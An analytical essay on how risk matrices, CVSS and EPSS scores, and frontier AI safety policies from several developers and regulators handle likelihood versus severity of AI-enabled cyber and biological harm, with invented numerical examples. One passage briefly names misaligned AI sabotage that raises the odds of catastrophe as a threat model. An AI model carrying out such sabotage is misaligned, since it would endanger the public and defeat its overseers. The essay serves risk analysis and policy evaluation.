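The CVSS base score combines how hard a flaw is to exploit with what a successful attacker could do to the system. It measures difficulty by fixed features of the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a password or has to get a user to click something. The attacker's skill is not a factor, so an AI gain leaves the base score unchanged. Version 4.0, released in 2023, has a separate entry for whether exploit code exists. The default setting is that attackers already use the flaw, and the score falls if nobody knows of an exploit. That reduction no longer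 applies once an AI model writes a working exploit.

EPSS should respond more directly, because it is a statistical model of exploitation and FIRST updates its scores daily. But the model is trained on past attacks, so if AI shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation, the scores may be too low until the new pattern appears in the data.

Using CVSS for the impact axis of a matrix and EPSS for the likelihood axis counts ease of exploitation twice. Neither score includes the firm's own loss, which may be trivial for a test machine but ruinous for a payroll server. Official guidance can also confuse likelihood with impact. Quinn and colleagues write that a vulnerability's severity "increases exponentially after it becomes publicly known". Publicity makes exploitation more likely, but a successful exploit does the same harm as before, so an assessor who took the sentence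 literally would raise the impact rating when only the likelihood rating should rise.

### A fivefold rise inside one cell

Suppose each band in the invented firm's matrix covers a factor of ten. One likelihood band runs from 1% to 10% a year, and one impact band runs from $0.3 million to $3 million.

| Invented firm | Expected attacks a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
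| Before the gain | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | 1–10%, $0.3–3 million |
| After the gain | 9% | $1.2 million | $108,000 | 1–10%, $0.3–3 million |

Expected loss is 5.4 times as high, but the cell is the same. (The chance of at least one attack, 8.7%, falls in the same band as the 9%.) The cell covers expected losses from $3,000 to $300,000 a year, so a change of this size can easily fit within it.

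The result depends heavily on the starting point. If the firm had started above 2.2%, the same 4.5-fold rise in frequency would have moved it into the next band. The 20% rise in damage would have crossed a boundary only if the average loss had started above $2.5 million. Such a matrix can easily miss a moderate rise in impact, so an empty impact column in a list of changes is poor evidence that attacks have not become more damaging.

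The firm is now at 9%, so the rating will change if the next AI model raises the frequency by just 12%. A reader of the register would probably blame that model for an increase that mostly happened earlier. NIST warns that assigning borderline risks to one band or another can significantly affect priorities, and it suggests getting better information about the risk. That would not help here, because the firm's figures are already exact and the bands still hide the change. Recording the underlying numbers next to the cell would solve this.

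Narrower bands also help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the format of the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the country could face. The register's likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. On this scale the invented firm moves up one band, from 1–5% to 5–25%.

### A rare attack behind the average

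Now suppose the firm's 9% annual frequency covers two kinds of attack. Routine attacks have a frequency of 8.9% a year and cost $0.3 million each. Rare, severe attacks have a frequency of 0.1% a year and cost $80 million each.

8.9% × $0.3 million = $26,700 a year

0.1% × $80 million = $80,000 a year

The combined row still shows 9% and about $1.2 million, although no attack costs close to $1.2 million. The rare attack accounts for three quarters of the expected loss. If AI doubles the rare attack's probability to 0.2%, expected loss rises by 75%, from about $107,000 to $187,000. The combined row becomes 9.1% and about $2.1 million, which is still in the same cell.

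An assessor who doesn't want to use the average has to choose another loss to represent the row, and then has to match it to the right likelihood:

| Entry for the same invented firm | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, chance of any attack | 9% | $1.2 million | $107,000 |
| Most common loss, chance of any attack | 9% | $0.3 million | $27,000 |
| Worst loss, chance of that loss | 0.1% | $80 million | $80,000 |
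| Worst loss, chance of any attack | 9% | $80 million | $7.2 million |

The last row mistakenly combines the worst loss with the chance of any loss, which overstates the expected loss by a factor of 67. Someone who fills in NIST's forms literally will make the same mistake, because NIST defines the likelihood of impact as the chance of any harm, whatever its size, but its template for listing harms has a column headed "maximum impact".

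The National Risk Register avoids this by rating a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of each emergency. According to Sutherland and colleagues, the likelihood rating applies to that scenario, not to the emergency in general. The drawback, as with the 1977 American standard's rule of rating the worst consequence, is that routine attacks can become more common without changing the entry's position in the matrix.

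The bottom band is also a problem for rare events because it has no lower limit. If AI raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the entry would stay in the "below 0.2%" band. Firms with a similar bottom band could record the estimated probability of each risk in it, even if the estimate is rough.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

Comparing ratings before and after an AI gain only works if the matrix ranks risks correctly. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that matrices often can't. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One cause is "range compression", where very different risks receive identical ratings, as happened to the invented firm. The 10% figure depends on how the hazards are distributed, so it may not apply to a particular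 risk register.

Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the small spills a medium risk and the large one a high risk, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

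The worst case arises when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common events tend to be mild and severe events rare. An invented two-by-two grid shows why. It counts a likelihood above 50% and a loss above $5 million as high. A risk that is high on one axis is "medium", and one that is high on neither is "low".

| Invented risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
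|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $1 million | Medium | $0.7 million |
| B | 40% | $4 million | Low | $1.6 million |
| C | 10% | $7 million | Medium | $0.7 million |

B has more than twice the expected loss of A or C but gets the lowest rating. The three risks lie on a straight line along which the chance falls by 10 percentage points for every extra $1 million of loss, and every "low" risk on that line has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one. Ranking these risks by coin toss would do better, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

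Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's paper, adds that such negative correlations are quite common. Cyberattacks plausibly fit the pattern. In the original figures for the invented sector, a firm was 16 times as likely to suffer a $250,000 loss as a $10 million loss, but the larger loss contributed more to the expected total loss.

Some of these errors are avoidable. Krisper sets out three conditions that Cox proposed. Every risk with the top rating should be greater than every risk with the bottom rating, a small change in the inputs should not move a risk straight from bottom to top, and risks with the same rating should be roughly equal. With evenly spaced bands and three ratings, a three-by-three or four-by-four grid has only one colouring that meets these conditions. Few designers seem to check their matrices against them. A summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers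 (SPE) reports that most of the papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Krisper lists 24 problems, from choosing the factors to making the final decision. Several concern the common practice of numbering the bands and multiplying the numbers. On a scale from 1 to 5, moving likelihood from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while moving it from 4 to 5 raises the score by a quarter. If each band covers a factor of ten, both moves may represent the same tenfold increase in attacks. The change in score therefore doesn't show how much an AI model has changed the risk. A scale that starts at zero is worse, because a catastrophe with a "very low" likelihood scores zero however bad it would be.

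Another of Krisper's examples compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 6 and the plane 4. The example is stronger than Krisper suggests, because he puts the plane's yearly leakage at double the car's, when it is almost eight times as much (200 litres against 26).

Some of the 24 problems also affect other methods. Krisper, who is developing a quantitative alternative, concedes that any method can leave out an important factor and that assessors may wait years to learn whether they were right. Both problems are serious when AI models change faster than incidents are recorded.

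A firm that works down a correctly ranked priority list may still not choose the best set of measures. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that this can happen when the measures' benefits are correlated. For instance, the top two defences on the list may both stop the same AI-written phishing emails, so buying the second adds little protection. A lower-ranked defence against a different attack could then be the better purchase.

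### How people read the National Risk Register format

Sutherland and colleagues tested whether people understand risk matrices in two online experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks in a format based on the National Risk Register. In the harder questions, they had to compare changes, for example by identifying which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more. A manager who reads a risk register before and after an AI gain has to make the same kind of comparison.

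In the first experiment, 1,426 people answered 18 comparison questions using one of four formats. The average score was 7.60 with a standard matrix, 7.20 with a matrix with square cells, 7.75 with a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, and 7.21 with a short text and no grid. Only the logarithmic matrix group scored significantly higher than the text group, and the difference was small. Participants did well on questions that only required reading the grid, averaging about 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8, so most of the difficulty lay in judging the size of differences.

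The second experiment had 1,273 participants and also varied the labels on the axes. Each band stood for a value five times as large as the one before. Some participants saw the bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The average comparison score was 7.61 out of 18 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which participants could read directly from the second set, but that set kept a clear advantage without those questions.

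This is good evidence for changing the labels, which takes almost no effort. It is weaker evidence about professional risk managers, since most participants had no experience with risk matrices. Even with the better labels, participants got over 40% of the comparison questions wrong, and they saw only one or two risks at a time.

The participants also slightly preferred reducing impact to reducing likelihood when both options cost the same. In the first experiment, the average was 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to +1 (always impact), or choosing impact about 55% of the time. The shape of the matrix made no detectable difference.

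### The case for keeping the matrix

Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to get timely results from a workshop and present complicated data concisely, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who used public health data to examine Cox's concern about negative correlation, also consider matrices useful for promoting discussion. These claims are reasonable as far as meetings are concerned, but Krisper argues that there is almost no evidence that matrices improve decisions, and that people may mistake the satisfaction of having discussed a risk for progress in reducing it.

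Julian Talbot also criticizes Cox's paper for defining consequences poorly and grouping probabilities without describing them. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between assessors about which band to choose, but they would not help with range compression or reversed rankings, which occur even when assessors agree on the exact numbers.

A more promising defence is to use the matrix only as a first screen, with detailed analysis for whatever passes. Cox doubted even this. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together, but says that otherwise they do not necessarily identify the most serious problems. For the invented firm, a screen that dropped every scenario below 1% a year would exclude the $80 million attack, and with it three quarters of the expected loss, before the analysis began. A firm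 that wants a simple screen could instead let through any scenario whose worst plausible loss it could not survive, however unlikely.

Logarithmic bands deal with part of Cox's critique. Suppose every band on both axes covers a factor of ten, and the rating depends only on the sum of the two band numbers. All cells with the same sum then cover the same range of expected losses. For example, the cell for 1–10% and $0.3–3 million covers $3,000 to $300,000 a year, as does the cell for 10–100% and $30,000–300,000. The ranges for neighbouring sums overlap, so a risk with a sum one higher can still have a lower expected loss, but a risk with a sum at least two higher always has a higher one. This limits the errors, although a firm can still miss an almost hundredfold increase in expected loss if the rating stays the same.

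The most useful fix is to give severe cases their own rows. The invented firm would list routine ransomware at 8.9% and $0.3 million, and the severe attack at 0.1% and $80 million. Managers could then see the severe attack and ask how AI has changed its likelihood. Even with separate rows, though, a likelihood band can hide a change. If the band runs from 0.1% to 1%, doubling the severe attack's likelihood to 0.2% leaves it in the same band.

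### Separate factors or single values

The two invented examples suggest that risk matrices go wrong mostly when the assessor reduces likelihood and impact each to one value and then to a band. Critics sometimes blame the earlier step of separating the two factors.

In the first example, the bands hide the fivefold rise in expected loss. Recording the exact figures, 2% and $1 million before and 9% and $1.2 million after, shows the rise and still keeps likelihood and impact separate. Exact figures are not enough in the second example, where one row combines two kinds of attack. When the severe attack becomes twice as likely, the combined frequency rises only from 9% to 9.1%, but the average loss rises by 73%. A logarithmic decomposition therefore attributes about 98% of the increase to impact. If each kind of attack has its own row, the whole increase is attributed to likelihood, because neither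 kind has become more damaging. The answer to whether AI raised likelihood or impact thus depends on whether the assessor averaged the two kinds of attack together.

Keeping the whole severity distribution removes the problem without merging the factors. On the firm's exceedance curve, the yearly chance of losing at least $80 million doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the chance of losing at least $0.3 million barely changes. The curve does not show whether several attacks are likely in the same year. Estimating that requires a further assumption about how the attacks are related.

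A distribution is harder to estimate than a single cell, and its tail is the hardest part. A firm with a 0.1% yearly chance of a severe attack would wait 1,000 years on average to see one. Quinn and colleagues recommend comparing past estimates with actual outcomes, which could improve the 8.9% figure within a few years if many similar firms pooled their records. For the 0.1% figure, the whole invented sector would average only one case a year, and AI may change the true rate before enough cases accumulate. The firm will have to rely on judgement for that number, but giving it a separate row lets other people see and challenge that judgement.

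## How frontier safety policies treat likelihood and severity

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to judge a new model's dangers before anyone has used it to cause harm. Many have published a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangers the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model proves capable enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the twelve define dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with those levels.

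These levels are called capability thresholds, and companies use them for much of what a risk matrix is used for elsewhere. A company decides in advance how bad a harm must be to count, then tests whether its model could contribute to such a harm, using capability as a proxy for likelihood. Five documents from four companies show how closely they follow this pattern: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and still sets out its own approach in the *Preparedness Framework*.

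### A minimum level of harm

The clearest definition is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where harm is "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe. The dollar thresholds differ by a factor of at least 200, so a cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be severe under the second framework but not the first.

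The other three companies describe the severity of harm in words rather than numbers. Google distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but gives no figure for either. Anthropic refers to the worst potential harms, such as existential threats, and declines to adopt a statutory definition in its frontier safety policy.

| Policy | Harm that qualifies | What a model must be able to do to reach a cyber threshold |
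|---|---|---|
| Google | "Severe", no figure | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High: automate attacks or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: break into many hardened critical systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Three tiers, the upper two close to High and Critical |
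| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | No cyber threshold |
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" (for cyber) | Contribute substantially to an attack or fraud scenario |

Meta's "significant" loss may be far smaller than OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars, because one of Meta's scenarios is an attacker ransoming a single company or stealing its critical intellectual property. Two developers could therefore agree fully about a model's capabilities but disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

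OpenAI and Meta also use nearly the same criteria to decide which dangers their policies cover. The harm must be plausible, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost without advanced AI) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI adds that it must be measurable. Plausibility is the criterion closest to likelihood, but it only requires that someone can describe a causal path to the harm, so a path with a one-in-a-million chance could qualify.

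Requiring harm to be immediate or irreversible tends to exclude losses that build up slowly. Meta handles those through other processes, though its policy includes large-scale fraud, where losses add up across many separate victims.

### Capability tests in place of a probability

Meta starts by listing the catastrophes it wants to prevent. It then works out scenarios that could lead to each, identifies the abilities an attacker would need from an AI model, and tests for those abilities. The three cyber outcomes on its list are cheaper or easier attacks that cause very large losses, automated exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a massive scale.

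For the first two, testing begins with simple hacking exercises such as those in Cybench. The measure is "pass@10", the chance that a model solves an exercise at least once in ten attempts. A model that scores below 75% in every category gets the rating "moderate or lower". If the attempts at an exercise are independent and each has the same chance p of success, a score of 75% means:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75, so p ≈ 13%

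A model can therefore reach the 75% mark while failing 87% of its individual attempts. This is sensibly cautious, because attackers can try again. But a failed attempt in a real attack may alert the victim, so the score is not the same as the chance of success in the yearly loss formula.

A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated "high" risk, pending harder tests. It keeps that rating if, for example, it can break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. The strongest models now solve all of Cybench, so their rating depends on the harder tests.

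Meta never estimates in these tests how many criminals would use the model or how often they would attack. Starting from outcomes gives Meta a better reason for choosing one test over another, but the rating still measures capability.

Google comes closer to measuring risk, at least in its wording. Its critical cyber level requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines likelihood and severity, so either more attacks or more damaging ones could meet the definition. Applying it literally would require a baseline, an estimate of the increase and a figure for "severe", none of which Google publishes in the framework. In practice, Google runs "early warning evaluations" of dangerous abilities, with alert thresholds set slightly below the critical level. If a model reaches none of the critical levels, Google considers its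 risk acceptable.

The two capability levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High and Critical, partly separate likelihood from severity. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors", and in cybersecurity the stated concern is more attacks of existing kinds. Critical capabilities create a new kind of threat, such as one person using AI to break into military or industrial systems. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, High capabilities mostly make scenarios already on the list more likely, while Critical capabilities add new scenarios.

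It is not clear how more attacks of the existing kind would add up to severe harm as the framework defines it. Ransomware costs the invented sector of 1,000 firms $108 million a year after the capability gain, so it would take about 1,850 such sectors to reach $200 billion in losses. OpenAI may mean a shift in the balance between attackers and defenders across the whole economy, or a few very large attacks among the many new ones, but the threshold does not distinguish between them.

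In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Frontier Governance Framework sets out tiers but does not attach probabilities to them. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources or technical assistance with known methods, Tier 2 covers removing the bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking at scale, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold. The examples for Tier 1 include coordinated campaigns against multiple organisations, so a large number of victims does not by itself put a model in a higher tier.

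A gain in cyber capability has the least direct effect under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyber. Anthropic must still publish a new risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which was written for California's law and also sorts capabilities into tiers.

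### Likelihood after safeguards

Likelihood matters more once a model has crossed a threshold and the company has to judge the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is and what it would lead to, how widely the model will be available, and how often related incidents have happened. It accepts the safeguards if they have reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. The decision depends on likelihood because the capability level has already fixed the severity.

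Anthropic's recommendations for the industry have the same structure. At the lower weapons threshold, a developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". For misaligned AI, the concern is sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" or "substantially".

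Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that analyzes the absolute risk remaining for each threat. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk". But the policy itself requires reasoning and conclusions about the level of risk, which need not be numerical.

The precise figures in the policies mostly describe the model. Anthropic defines one sign of automated research as a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Meta gives pass rates for hacking exercises and an illustrative minimum rate of safe responses to questions about biological weapons, but it states its conclusions about harm in words. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels" for release in the company's own app.

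None of the five documents defines its thresholds by a probability of harm, though all the companies consider likelihood in some form when they judge safeguards. An outsider cannot tell from the word "acceptable" whether a company would tolerate a yearly chance of harm of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

How much a model increases the likelihood of harm also depends on the baseline. Google defines its misuse levels against a world without generative AI, but when judging residual risk it may take into account equally capable, less protected models from other companies. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the other developer.

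Judging a model by its marginal risk is fair, but it can hide a large total risk. Suppose that the first of ten equally capable models raises successful attacks in the invented sector from 20 to 90 a year, and that the other nine add almost none. Nine developers can truthfully report a negligible increase, although each of their models could have caused the whole rise if released first. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. An assessor needs the marginal figure to inform the decision to release a model, and the absolute figure to judge how much danger the firms are in.

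### When the worst case gets worse

A minimum level of harm corresponds to one point on the exceedance curve. If the minimum is $1 billion, only the probability of losing at least that much matters, regardless of how the curve changes beyond that point.

For example, suppose an invented country has a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $2 billion, and a new AI model changes this in one of two ways:

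| Invented case | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss a year | Yearly chance of losing at least $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | 1% |
| AI makes the attack more likely | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million | 2% |
| AI makes the attack more damaging | 1% | $4 billion | $40 million | 1% |

Expected loss doubles whether the attack becomes more likely or more damaging, but the chance of a qualifying event rises only if the attack becomes more likely. A company that checked only whether severe harm had become more likely would miss the increase in damage. With a second threshold at $3 billion, the company would detect it.

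Few of the cyber policies have such a step. Google has one critical cyber level and nothing above it. In April 2026 it introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, but only for weapons and misalignment, so no level covers growth in medium-sized cyber losses either. Google also requires a new assessment when a material gain in capability could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. That assessment could reveal that the worst case has become worse, but only if someone notices that the reasons included a limit on damage.

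Meta rates a model "critical", the level above "high", if further development alone could contribute to a catastrophe, or if the model would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. The two ratings do not differ by the size of the harm, so a model that made the same attack ten times as damaging could remain "high". Meta does include new risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot bound, which offers some protection against harms with no clear upper limit.

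OpenAI's Critical level would cover some increases in severity, because AI that can break into many hardened systems could do more damage than AI that only speeds up ordinary crime. It would not cover an increase that involved neither greater autonomy nor new methods, such as ransomware crews learning from an AI model which systems a victim most needs. Only the weapons thresholds clearly distinguish levels of severity, with Anthropic's higher one concerning events at least as bad as COVID-19.

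### The EU Code's two routes to risk

European rules call for the estimate that the company policies mostly lack. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow the Code assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify.

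The Code lets a provider use a risk score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A matrix may be verbal ("unlikely" and "high") or numerical (a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros). If the ranges were narrow enough, a numerical matrix would let a regulator see which factor had changed. With a verbal matrix, a provider could comply and still hide a fivefold increase in expected loss inside one cell, as the invented firm did.

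The estimate also supplements capability thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these models, a developer's framework must describe its "systemic risk tiers" and the safeguards each one requires. It must also forecast, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Any probabilities in this forecast are for when a capability will arrive, not for the harm that might follow.

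For cyberattacks and weapons, the Code describes two ways AI can raise risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, describes them as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers and greatly raising the harm an attack could do. OpenAI uses almost the same words. Lower barriers mainly mean more attackers and a higher chance of success, while greater harm should mean more damage per successful attack.

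The second correspondence is weaker than it appears. OpenAI's examples for cyberattacks include automated discovery of vulnerabilities and "attack scaling", which would mostly produce more attacks or more successful ones. "Impact" here can mean the total damage from an operation against many victims, which an insurer would record as higher frequency.

The distinction between likelihood and severity also tends to disappear when developers set thresholds. In the August 2025 version of its template, METR suggested a single cyber tier for a model that could carry out damaging attacks at no more than the cost of human experts. A model would pass the test for this tier if it could solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. METR explained that such a model could increase both the frequency and the scale of attacks. That is probably right, but passing the test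 does not show how much of the added risk comes from each. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers, so a developer could write one for lower barriers and another for greater damage.

### California's single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Large developers must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. OpenAI's summary of the definition leaves out injuries.

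The definition gives a number for severity and describes likelihood only as "material." That word presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but two developers could set the threshold at very different probabilities.

The words "single incident" matter most for cybercrime, where large totals often come from many modest losses. A 20% rise in the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 would add $3.3 billion a year, more than three times California's $1 billion threshold. If that increase came from thousands of separate frauds and ransomware attacks, none would come near the threshold, so AI could cause several billion dollars of extra damage every year without an incident that meets the law's definition.

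Linked attacks are harder to classify. Suppose criminals use one AI tool and one software flaw to attack 1,000 firms in a week, and each firm loses $1.2 million. The total of $1.2 billion qualifies if the campaign counts as one incident, but each loss falls far short if the break-ins are counted separately. The attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, at £440 million or less, would fall short even if counted as one incident. Much of the cost of a cyberattack is also lost business, which may not count as property damage or loss.

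For cyberattacks, the law also requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the AI tool through each stage, even though the loss is the same as if the model had acted alone.

One reason for a narrow definition is that a single large incident is easier to recognise than a trend. Another is that ordinary criminal law already covers fraud and ransomware. The definition works for triggering legal duties, but it is a poor measure of whether AI is making cybercrime worse. Developers can choose to include scattered losses, as Meta does in its fraud category, although Meta's phrase "significant financial loss" doesn't specify how large the total must be.

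### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

The main objection to capability thresholds is that capability is a poor proxy for risk. A threshold defined only by test results does not account for other factors that affect risk. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only vetted users have access, and more dangerous if victims are slow to repair their systems. A model can also become riskier without improving, as more criminals learn to use it.

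In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues judged risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has also favoured using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds.

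The invented sector shows how this would work. It originally had one attack a year that cost $10 million or more. Suppose a developer decides that AI must not push this above four a year, and expects 30 attackers to make 100 attempts each. If one successful attack in twenty is that costly, the highest tolerable chance of success is:

4 ÷ (3,000 attempts × 5%) = 2.7%

Experts would then estimate which test score corresponds to a 2.7% chance of success against real firms, and that score would become the capability threshold. The developer could check a new model against it without estimating the whole risk again.

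The threshold needs to change when the assumptions behind this calculation change. If attackers made only 1,500 attempts, the limit would be 5.3%. If one successful attack in ten cost at least $10 million, it would fall to 1.3%, which is below the success rate before AI improved. The threshold would therefore permit less capability if the worst case became more severe.

The estimates behind such a threshold would be very rough. The SaferAI study estimated yearly losses in a single ransomware scenario, and the top of its range was almost 200 times the bottom. If a company had to stop development whenever its estimate crossed the threshold, the decision would depend largely on which experts it chose, and the company would have a strong incentive to choose optimistic ones.

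It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its policy now relies more on written arguments for safety than on fixed safety levels. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Both responses are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that companies can simply measure capability but must guess at risk.

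The compromise is still the best option, provided that companies publish the risk estimates behind their thresholds. Without those estimates, an outsider cannot tell whether a company assumed ten attackers or 10,000 when it set a threshold, or how much loss it assumed from each attack. Even an estimate with a range spanning a factor of 200 would show which assumptions matter most, and incident data could then prove some of them wrong.

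## Biological risk: more people able to cause harm, or worse harm

Biological weapons are the best test of the distinction between likelihood and severity, because developers set separate thresholds that seem to correspond to the two. An AI model that helps novices reproduce a known threat mainly raises likelihood, because more people could attack. If a model instead helps experts create a new threat, it mainly raises severity, because the worst attack could be deadlier.

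### The lower and higher thresholds

OpenAI's second and third tiers for biological and chemical threats roughly follow this division, as do Anthropic's lower and higher thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help makes possible | Factor it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats | Likelihood |
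| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using known weapons | Likelihood |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Experts, or nobody if the AI works alone | Creating novel threats, or producing known or novel ones without human work | Severity, but also likelihood |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams short of rare expertise | Developing novel weapons | Severity, but also likelihood |

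The two higher thresholds fit less neatly into likelihood or severity. A model can reach OpenAI's Tier 3 either by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or by carrying out the whole production process for an already regulated one. The second ability would remove the need for skilled people without changing the worst case, so it would affect likelihood.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the CB-2 threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and Anthropic considers such talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Replacing it would let more teams try, which would make the most severe kind of attack more likely without necessarily making it worse. Anthropic revised the threshold in August. According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new wording covers only substitution for scarce human expertise.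 Read strictly, it could miss a model that helps the world's best experts do things they could not do unaided, which is the purest case of greater severity.

The lower threshold also has a severity condition. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial page that quotes Anthropic's policy, gives the CB-1 wording as weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", so help with a weapon that could kill only a handful of people would not count. On an exceedance curve, CB-1 therefore concerns an increase in the yearly chance of catastrophes that were already possible, while CB-2 concerns the most severe outcomes, at the far end of the curve.

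### Where models stood in autumn 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. In June it had already called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again placed it below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises in which teams used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days for the same work without it, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so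 far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

Saving an expert two or three weeks affects the likelihood of harm because it allows more attempts, while a feasible new design would be a sign that the worst case is more severe. The exercises show clear progress on speed and much less on feasibility.

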